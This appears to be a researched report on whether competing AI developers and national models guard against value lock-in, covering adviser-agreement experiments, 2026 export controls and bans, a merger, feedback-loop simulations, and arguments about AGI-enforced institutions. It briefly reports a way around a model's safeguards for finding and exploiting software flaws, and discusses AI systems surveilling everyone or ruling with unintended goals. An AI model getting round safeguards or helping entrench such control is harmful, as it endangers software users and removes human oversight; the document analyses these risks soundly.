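In an early experiment, 252 people read one, two or three AI-written answers about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some answers correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. People who saw contradictory answers thought the AI was less capable but did better on questions about the text, perhaps because they read it more carefully. Both effects were stronger with two answers than with three. The answers supposedly came from one assistant, so it is unclear whether a contradiction between two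 companies' assistants would have the same effects.

Agreement between answers tends to reassure people, even though a model that has learned something false may repeat it each time. In a small study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw ten answers from the same model treated their consistency as a sign of accuracy. One said that the ten answers gave "a little bit more confirmation".

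In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured how agreement and disagreement among AI advisers affect people's decisions. In their main study, 260 people in Japan made 50 predictions each, such as whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. The advisers were simple statistical models, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions.

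People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were no better than three. When the five split three to two, seeing their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task.

The results for three advisers show both the value of a dissenting adviser and the danger of a unanimous panel:

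| Task | Kept a correct answer when all three advisers were wrong | Kept a correct answer when two of the three were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all three were right | Corrected a wrong answer when two of the three were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenter made people far more likely to keep a correct answer that the majority rejected, but also less likely to correct a mistake. Unanimous advice persuaded many more people to change their minds but did not make them much more accurate. When all three advisers contradicted a person's first answer on the income task, the final answer was right 57% of the time, compared with 51% when only two did. One participant wrote of a majority, "I felt I had to go along." If a Chinese, an American and a French assistant all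 give the same wrong answer, users who had the right answer may well abandon it.

These results could also mean that people favour the adviser who agrees with them. Each prediction had only two possible answers, so whenever exactly two advisers contradicted a person, the third agreed with that person. People kept their own answer in most of these cases, but they may have given less weight to the advice because the panel was divided, which would be fairly sensible. People's first answers were right about 64% of the time. If everyone's errors were independent, two advisers who contradicted both the person and the third adviser would be right only about 57% of the time, so keeping one's own answer would be a small mistake. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test whether people preferred an adviser because it agreed with them.

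This preference may be stronger on political questions, because people care about the answers and seldom learn that they were wrong. The participants in this experiment had no stake in a stranger's income. They also had to read every adviser's explanation and answer a question about it, whereas an ordinary user can stop at the first answer that sounds right.

A single assistant can present both sides of a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), one model explained why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People who saw both explanations were less likely to trust the model when it was wrong, but they did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine. One company would still control both explanations and could leave the same facts out of each.

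Companies could also offer different models for different political views. Hall thinks this might stop any one company from dictating values to everyone, but worries about people choosing an AI that "only tells you things you already believe". People could then pick an assistant that agrees with them once and never see the answers that might have changed their minds.

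## The record of government controls and mergers

The last of the five conditions is that the variety persists. Nobody can test that over decades yet, but in 2026 the American and Chinese governments both tried new ways of controlling who can get access to an AI model. In the same year, two of the few developers outside those countries agreed to merge.

### The American order on Fable and Mythos

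On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

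The government was worried about hacking, not politics. Mayer Brown cites press reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. An attacker could supposedly use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describes the technique as narrow. It says the demonstration Anthropic saw exposed only a few minor, already public flaws that other companies' models could also find.

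The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26, a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again but did not restore access to Fable 5. On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). In November, Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2.

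The precedent matters more than the loss of one assistant for less than three weeks, which is only an inconvenience to someone who compares several. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the technology stayed in the country. The June letter treated it as one. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that the department may not have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government has since withdrawn it, so the courts may never settle the question.

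If the department has this power, a letter from it could cut off the rest of the world from any American assistant. Competition between American companies offers little protection, because they all answer to the same department. A person in Brazil who compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could lose all three through one government's decision. On June 26, another American developer released its newest models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

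### China's draft export list

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

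The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities. The draft names no models, but PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max among those above that size. A model trained on what the government classes as "important data" would face restrictions whatever its size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

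The controls would have wide exemptions. They would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that they also would not apply to technology that is already public, and that developers who release open-source technology would get simpler licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the controls as distinguishing between offering a service and handing over the technology behind it.

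This distinction could work against people who want uncensored answers. The draft lets foreigners keep using a Chinese company's website or app, where the company can filter the answers. It would control transfers of the model itself, which outsiders can run without the filter and retrain. If Beijing applied the rules strictly to the largest new models, foreigners could still ask those models questions, but only in the form that the developer and its regulators had approved.

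So far there is little sign that China's proposed export controls have stopped companies from releasing models openly. Companies have had to register certain transfers since October 16, pending final rules. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also be downloaded within days of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. The public comment period closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December.

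The draft may still be a step towards tighter control. AsiaOne carries a Reuters report that Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* describes Beijing as trying to balance competitive models, security and control. This fits Webster's view that the government has not yet decided how open it wants Chinese AI to be. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) presents the draft mainly as clarifying the limits for companies expanding abroad. Clearer limits could encourage some releases, since developers would have less to fear from publishing models that the rules allow.

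People in China already have far less variety in the AI assistants they can use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their assistants there, and any company that wanted to would have to register with the regulator and follow its content rules. Some people get around the Great Firewall to use ChatGPT. Foreign assistants could become ordinary products in China only if both the American companies and the Chinese government changed their policies.

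### The ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies

On October 19, the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order that bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Agencies may not buy its products and must remove any they already have. The order is dated July 24, almost three months earlier. Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

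Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a council reviews the government's suppliers for possible security risks and recommends which to exclude. Homeland Security then decides whether to order an exclusion for civilian agencies, the Defense Department decides for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a supplier has limited recourse once an order is issued.

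The stated reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, and the notice warns that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American information. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of "overstretching" the idea of national security, as Chan reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (2026).

The order does not stop Americans from using DeepSeek at home or at most private companies. It covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which could include software that runs an open-weight DeepSeek model on an American server. Such software sends nothing to China, so the main worry about data would not apply to it. Agencies can ask for exceptions, but a software company that wants federal customers now has a reason to avoid DeepSeek altogether, because maintaining two versions of a product is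 expensive. The ban could affect private customers too, though nobody seems to have measured this.

By February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had proposed banning Chinese models from state devices. One executive order went beyond devices and barred everyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Such an order could affect students at public universities who want to compare DeepSeek's answers with another model's, depending on how officials interpret it.

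### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also reduce variety by pressuring domestic developers. The White House memorandum on "ideological neutrality" applies such pressure through contract conditions. The Pentagon went further by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The effects could spread beyond the Pentagon. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised government contractors to list every use of Anthropic's technology, including in their commercial business, and to prepare to do without it.

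Courts have disagreed about whether the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk were legal. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

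People can reasonably disagree about whether the government or the company posed the threat. One view is that the government punished a company for its values, and that other developers will learn not to set limits that officials dislike. The other is that an elected government should not depend on a model whose maker can decide what the military may do with it. The second argument is a serious one for anyone who worries about a company's values becoming permanent. But if the government can make every American developer drop such limits, American models will become more alike on the questions where a company's refusal might matter most. It is unclear whether other developers have changed their limits because of the case.

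The four government actions had very different effects on what ordinary people could use:

| Action | Access to the online service | Access to downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable and Mythos | Cut off worldwide for almost three weeks | None existed |
| China's draft export list | No change | Released models exempt; some new ones might need a licence |
| US order on DeepSeek | No change outside civilian agencies | No change outside civilian agencies |
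| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | No change for the public | None existed |

### A merger and Europe's choice

Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, counts only two leading laboratories outside the United States and China, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. On September 16, Cohere signed an agreement to combine with Germany's Aleph Alpha, a plan the companies had announced in April. The new company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed regulators' approval in September, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year.

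Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but a person familiar with it told the Canadian news site BetaKit that Cohere was really buying Aleph Alpha, the smaller company. Schwarz Group, a German retailer that already owns part of Aleph Alpha, plans to invest €500 million. The combined company will reportedly be worth $20 billion, although Cohere's revenue last year was only $240 million, according to Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026).

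The deal removes less variety than a merger of two developers in two countries might suggest, because Aleph Alpha had stopped competing with the largest general models in 2024. Deutscher describes Aleph Alpha's current business as small language models for companies and government agencies, plus help with using them. Few members of the public would have compared its answers with ChatGPT's. The concentration index for assistants would not change, since neither company appears in the figures.

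The merger could even add variety if it creates a company strong enough to last. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, promised to "bring Canadian-German values to this technology", but what that would mean in practice is unclear. Cohere sells mostly to businesses, and the audits of political answers did not find that the French models consistently took France's side.

Mistral, the other hope for a European option, plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, which is a lot for a European start-up but not for a leading AI developer. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion, more than four times as much, in one week of October.

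In October, European business and political leaders argued about whether Europe should keep trying to build the most advanced models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped. He argued that the owner of a closed model decides its price, which uses to allow and which versions stay available (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The June order supports this, since a decision in Washington cut European customers off from Fable overnight. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, also wants European models, mainly so that the profits from AI stay in Europe.

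On the other side, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the head of the legal software company Legora argue that Europe will gain more from using advanced AI than from building it, because using it is cheaper and lets European companies switch to whichever model is best. Mensch has an obvious interest in the outcome, but so does Legora, which benefits from a wide choice of suppliers.

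European policy has not settled on either side. In November, von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven large computing centres, or "gigafactories", at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and focusing on sectors such as health and manufacturing (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*). The centres would make it easier to train European models, but they do not guarantee that anyone will train them.

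The October debate was mostly about money and independence, but for value lock-in it matters more whether Europeans can have models with their own outlook without training them from scratch. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that this is partly possible, since most of the national lean they measured appeared in post-training, which a European company could redo on a Chinese open-weight model. However, some of the original model's restrictions may remain. Two of the four Qwen-based Japanese models that Ito and Takaguchi tested still hedged or refused in Chinese on subjects that Beijing restricts. This approach also works only while somebody else keeps releasing good open-weight models.

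### Why so few developers can keep up

Training a model costs roughly the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion do. Suppose, using invented figures, that training costs €1 billion a year and each customer brings in €50 a year after the cost of answering their questions. The developer needs 20 million customers to break even. A rival with 200 million could recover the same cost from €5 per customer, then use the rest to cut its price or train a much bigger model. If the better model attracts more customers, the rival's lead grows.

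A developer can escape this if a government or large industrial company funds its model for reasons other than profit. Cohere and Mistral both sell to customers who want an AI supplier that neither the United States nor China governs. But this market is small compared with the worldwide one, and its customers are mostly companies and governments. A model that a ministry uses to summarise documents may help national independence without giving the public another point of view.

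Advanced chips are the other constraint, and American controls keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. AsiaOne credits these controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. The United States later relaxed the controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term.

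Chip controls therefore involve a trade-off that seldom comes up in debates about them. There may be good security reasons for the controls, but they make it harder for any country other than the US and its partners to offer a model as good as the American ones. Selling the chips supports a wider variety of models, but it also strengthens developers that must follow Beijing's censorship rules.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and are currently only some months behind the strongest models American companies sell. The American companies also have stronger models they have not released, so the real gap is wider. Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2's test scores less than two months after GPT-5.2 was released, although such tests can overstate the ability of a model whose developer has prepared for them. Europe is further behind, since the leading Chinese open-weight models are better than Mistral's,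 but there is no good recent estimate of the gap in months.

A few months' delay hardly matters to a student who wants to know what happened in Tiananmen Square, because a model from last year can tell her as well as a new one. The delay has more effect on which assistant she uses, since most people choose one for homework, work or code and then ask it everything else. It would also matter a great deal if the most capable models gave their owners power that slightly weaker models could not match.

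### Open weights as a reserve

The best argument that the variety of models will last is that nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. If the Chinese government stopped all new releases, people around the world would still have copies of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and could keep running and retraining them.

The 2026 cases support this. Fable disappeared for everyone on the day of the order because Anthropic held the only usable copies. The Chinese draft does not cover technology that is already public. Even the ban on DeepSeek applies only to government agencies. An American company with no government customers can keep a DeepSeek model on its own computers regardless of either government's view of it.

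Very few people have a machine at home that can run the largest open models. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 15 of them just to hold the model. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would still take eight. In practice, most people could use such a model only through a company that runs it, and a government can pressure that company like any other. Smaller models can run on a laptop, as Fortune's test of DeepSeek showed, but they store less knowledge and are less accurate.

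Downloaded models also go out of date. A copy saved in 2026 will have no information about events in 2030 unless somebody retrains it or connects it to a search engine, and then its answers will depend on the text available at the time. Retraining can remove a refusal, as it did when Interpretic AI retrained Qwen, but some of the original slant may survive. People who later use the weights can change the model's behavior even if they can't find out how it was trained.

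Old copies of AI models can help protect against lock-in because they are out of date. If every developer's new models came to share some value over the next twenty years, the old copies would still give the earlier answers. But this protects people only if they consult the old copies, and very few people compare even the assistants they already have. The old copies also can't help with a value that models already shared in 2026.

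### Public money and changing leaders

Controls may also create alternatives, because governments that have lost access to a technology, or fear they might, have a reason to fund their own. MERICS's *China's AI development model* reports that American chip controls were part of the reason Chinese authorities began a huge programme to build and organise computing power. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicted that a January 2025 rule would give countries in its middle tier, which would have only partial access to American technology, an incentive to move towards open models. The rule would have controlled the weights of advanced models unless their developers published them. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, so the prediction was not tested.

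The events of 2026 fit this argument but do not prove it. Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan in April, seven weeks before the order on Fable, so the order cannot have caused it. Mistral's fundraising came afterwards, but investors had been interested in national AI suppliers for some time. Each country's attempt to protect itself may also give others a reason to add controls. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China's draft could be a response to Western countries' own sovereignty requirements.

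Models built this way might also do little for their users. A government that pays for a model has more influence over its answers than one that only regulates it. A citizen who could easily use only her own country's model would have no more choice than before.

Another reason for optimism is that leaders in AI have not stayed secure for long, so no company's values look close to permanent. ChatGPT has lost much of its lead in web visits, though mainly to other American companies. DeepSeek became famous almost overnight, though its surge soon faded. Frequent changes of leader protect people against one company's values much better than against values that American companies share or that the American government can require of them.

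A foreign developer's success can also lead governments to restrict it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Sinica Podcast. In October, China proposed restricting exports of models above a certain size, and Kimi K3 was above it. Both governments could therefore limit Moonshot's most capable model, which is also the one that would give users the strongest alternative to American assistants.

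## Simulations and long-run arguments about lock-in

Values could become fixed within fifty years even if people can still choose among American, Chinese and European models. Users and assistants might repeat each other's views until other views disappear, or governments might use advanced AI to enforce their values regardless of what people believe. Observing either process would take decades, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, simulations and arguments.

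### A feedback loop with one assistant

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* includes a mathematical model in which an assistant and its users can become certain of something false. The users, who never talk to one another, all estimate the same quantity, and each takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement of it every round. The assistant combines their estimates and tells everyone the result, which the users then combine with their own evidence.

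Users become too confident because they double count their own estimates. The assistant's answer already includes a user's earlier estimate, but the user treats it as independent evidence. The assistant then learns from the overconfident user and passes the overconfidence on to everyone else.

The outcome depends on the number of users, n, and on two levels of trust. The assistant gives each user's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's evidence as equal to one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong as it appears. The group settles on a false value if:

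n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from measurements grows only in proportion to time. New measurements soon have almost no effect, so early errors are never corrected. Below the threshold, the estimates converge on the truth. In numerical tests, the group found the truth when the product was 0.9 but settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

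Weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold with 100 users, and weights just above 0.001 are enough with a million. The researchers caution that a popular assistant won't automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each member of a large crowd less weight.

The model has only one assistant. However, the theorem behind it covers any pattern of trust, so it also gives results for two. Suppose there are 100 users, and that users and assistants give each other weights of 0.12 unless the table states otherwise:

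| Arrangement | Value to compare with 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one assistant | 1.44 | False certainty |
| Two assistants each serve, and learn from, a separate half of the users | 0.72 | Truth |
| Everyone uses both assistants and gives each a weight of 0.12 | 2.88 | False certainty |
| Everyone uses both assistants and gives each a weight of 0.06 | 1.44 | False certainty |

In this model, a second assistant helps only if its users and training data are separate from the first one's. When everyone uses both, each person's view comes back through both assistants, and people who fail to divide their trust between the two count it twice. Even complete separation only halves the value, which would make little difference if the value started far above 1.

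### Simulated people and real conversations

The researchers also ran the loop with 100 people simulated with OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano. Their initial views came from a debating forum on Reddit and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future young people. In each round they consulted an "authority", simulated with the same model, which had access to the group's views. On every topic the group ended up near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

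The instructions probably helped push the simulated people there. The researchers told them that the authority had expertise and that they must take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, whereas real users can stay undecided.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) found that the choice of model also matters. Groups of ten simulated people discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, with a single model playing everyone in a group. In a comparison test, the simulated people answered the same repeated survey without any discussion. Opinions were measured on a scale from −1 to 1, and the table gives their standard deviation, which started at 0.47.

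| Model | After discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The simulated people played by Claude Opus 5 came to agree even when they never heard from one another. Convergence in a simulation can therefore come from the model's own tendencies rather than a social process, and a researcher who runs a lock-in simulation on one model can't tell which caused it. Neither study gave its simulated people competing assistants to consult.

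*The Lock-in Hypothesis* looks for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party website. It extracts the ideas that people mentioned, picks out the 2.5% most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, and arranges the ideas in a tree of related topics. It counts messages as diverse if two ideas picked at random from them tend to lie far apart on the tree.

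If the loop is real, diversity should start to fall faster when the website switches to a new version of a model, because the new version has learned from more recent human text. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches that the researchers could test. The longer trends were less consistent, since diversity on value-related subjects fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

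The drops may have other explanations. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people may bring it more of those and fewer of the rest. The topics of people's messages are also a poor guide to their beliefs. Someone who asks about the same three subjects every week may not have changed any opinions. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

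WildChat covers only OpenAI's models. The paper mentions rival companies only as a possible complication, because some users may have switched to them during the year. It therefore does not test whether competing models weaken the loop.

### Several models learning from shared text

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, came closer to testing this, though their experiment had no users. They divided a fixed set of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured how well the models could predict passages of the original human text.

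The single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the data, but deteriorated quickly. Over the full ten rounds, the group of four models had the best average score. The group of sixteen started poorly and improved. When Hodel and West used a model almost three times as large, the group of sixteen did best. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with human text in each round helped, but hardly changed the best number of models.

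This suggests that variety becomes more valuable the longer models train on each other's writing. But as Hodel and West acknowledge, part of the benefit probably comes from dividing the text among more models, rather than from variety itself. Each model then trains on less of the text, which helps once the text has become bad. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the test measured only how well they predicted text, so a group of models could do well on it and still express all the same moral opinions.

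*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to a standard mathematical model in which people repeatedly average the views of those they listen to. The AI learns from everyone's current beliefs and feeds a summary back. With or without the AI, everyone ends up with the same belief, because everyone is connected to everyone else at least indirectly. The paper therefore examines how close this shared belief comes to the average of all the evidence people had at the start.

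If the AI system updates quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably makes beliefs more accurate across different kinds of society, because the system keeps relearning beliefs it has already influenced. But local systems that each learn about a single topic from people with first-hand knowledge of it make beliefs about every topic more accurate than they would be without AI. Replacing these local systems with one global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

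National assistants have little in common with these local systems. A local system might learn about Nigerian clinics from the people who work in them, whereas American and Chinese assistants answer questions on any subject and were trained on many of the same web pages. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case of several competing global systems to future research.

### Two populations, two assistants

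A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what might happen in that case. Two equally large populations each have their own assistant, which always repeats the average view of its home population. In every round, people move 10% of the way towards what their assistant tells them.

In each round, the distance between a person's view and their population's average shrinks by 10%. After 20 rounds, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original size. The variance depends on the square of this distance, so it falls to about 1.5% of its original value. The two populations' averages never move, so the gap between them stays the same.

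Someone who compared the two assistants would find that their answers differed as sharply as ever, but couldn't tell from those answers that people within each country had almost stopped disagreeing with each other.

Now suppose that everyone takes a share s of their questions to the other country's assistant. In every round, each population then moves towards the other by 0.1 × s of the gap, so the gap is multiplied by 1 − 0.2s.

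| Consultations with the other country's assistant | Gap left after 20 rounds | Variance left within each population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 96% | 1.5% |
| 14% | 57% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 12% | 1.5% |

If each assistant instead repeated the average view of all its users, including foreign ones, the assistants' views would also become more similar. The gap in the 14% row would then fall to about 37%.

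Views in separate markets can thus lock in separately, each around its own average. Consulting both assistants and splitting the difference does not help, because it reduces the only disagreement left, which is between the markets. Foreign assistants add more variety when people use them to find facts and arguments that their own assistant leaves out, since a new argument can lead someone to a view that neither assistant expresses.

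Real people are also more stubborn than the ones in this calculation. If they moved 10% of the way towards the assistant's view in every round, but also 5% of the way back towards their original view, their differences would settle at a third of the original size, leaving about 11% of the variance. The process might also be slow. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At that pace, a person who started one standard deviation from the average would need almost half a year to move 10% of the way there, so 20 rounds would take about nine years. New events and arguments would change many people's minds in the meantime.

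### Why advanced AI could make institutions last

Lock-in through power doesn't require persuading anyone. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of the reasons past governments haven't lasted. Foreign armies invade, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Rulers age and die, and their successors want something else. Soldiers join coups, and inventions such as the printing press help new ideas spread.

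Their argument has three steps. First, an institution could preserve its values exactly. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. But an institution could store an AI system that understands its values and consult it about each new case. Digital error correction and copies in many places would make accidental loss extremely unlikely.

Second, AI systems that share the institution's goals could do the work that now depends on officials and soldiers. Human-level ability would be enough. To keep their goals from drifting, the institution could regularly reset the systems to a tested version, have some supervise others, and put hard decisions to a vote among many copies. If certain arguments kept changing the systems' values, it could keep the systems away from those arguments, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

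Third, an institution that already dominated the world could stop anyone from overthrowing it. It could run enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person if it had to. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power that Finnveden and colleagues attribute to a human brain, and they expect that price to fall substantially.

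They consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain, partly because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the intended goals. They argue that such stability is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

"AGI and Lock-in" mostly assumes that global lock-in would come through a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could arise if one power won outright, or if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself. Several AI powers would prevent this kind of lock-in for as long as none of them wins and they don't agree to create such an institution.

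AI could also make agreement easier. Rival governments find it hard to trust each other's promises because either side can break them later. With AGI, they could jointly design systems to enforce a compromise and give those systems enough military power to do so. The lock-in would then reflect more than one set of values, but having several powers would not prevent it.

Global lock-in may not need a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default once no major inventions remain, people no longer age, and anyone can cheaply build AI systems that stay loyal to whatever goal they are given and pursue it as well as they would any other. In that case, having several powers would not prevent lock-in.

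Rivalry might still delay lock-in. A dominant institution could run slow and expensive checks on its AI systems, because it could ban any faster but less reliable competitor. Governments in a race would be tempted to skip those checks, which would make their AI less dependable at preserving fixed values. But if efforts to control AI fail, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result is a world ruled by AI systems with unintended goals.

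Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A foreign AI model could also show people how life in their country compares with life elsewhere, but this threatens a regime only while it depends on people who can lose faith in it.

### What several AI powers would change

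In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes seven developments that could fix values for a very long time. He discusses some of the effects listed in the last column of this table, and the rest follow from how each mechanism works.

| Development | How it could fix values | Effect of having several AI powers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-based institutions | AI enforces a constitution | Several locked-in blocs |
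| Immortality | The same rulers stay in power | Several blocs, with a delay if rivals depose some rulers |
| Designed beings | Makers choose the values of new AIs and children | Several blocs |
| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unchangeable | Neither blocks nor delays it |
| Extreme technological progress | No inventions remain to upset the existing order | Delay at most, and a race could hasten it |
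| Global concentration of power | No rivals remain | Blocked while the balance of power holds |
| Lasting advantage for defenders | Nobody can conquer anybody else | Permanent blocs |

Four of the seven could leave the world divided into blocs. MacAskill points out that a country could use AGI to lock in its values at home without ruling anyone else. Two countries could also sign a treaty that AGI enforces, if each could check that the other's military and police systems would obey the treaty.

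A ruler who never died would not need a successor. In MacAskill's example, Stalin trains an AI to imitate his personality closely and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A foreign rival could still defeat such a regime, unless defence had become much easier than attack. In that case, every bloc could keep what it held, and the balance of power that once protected variety would also keep each ruler in place.

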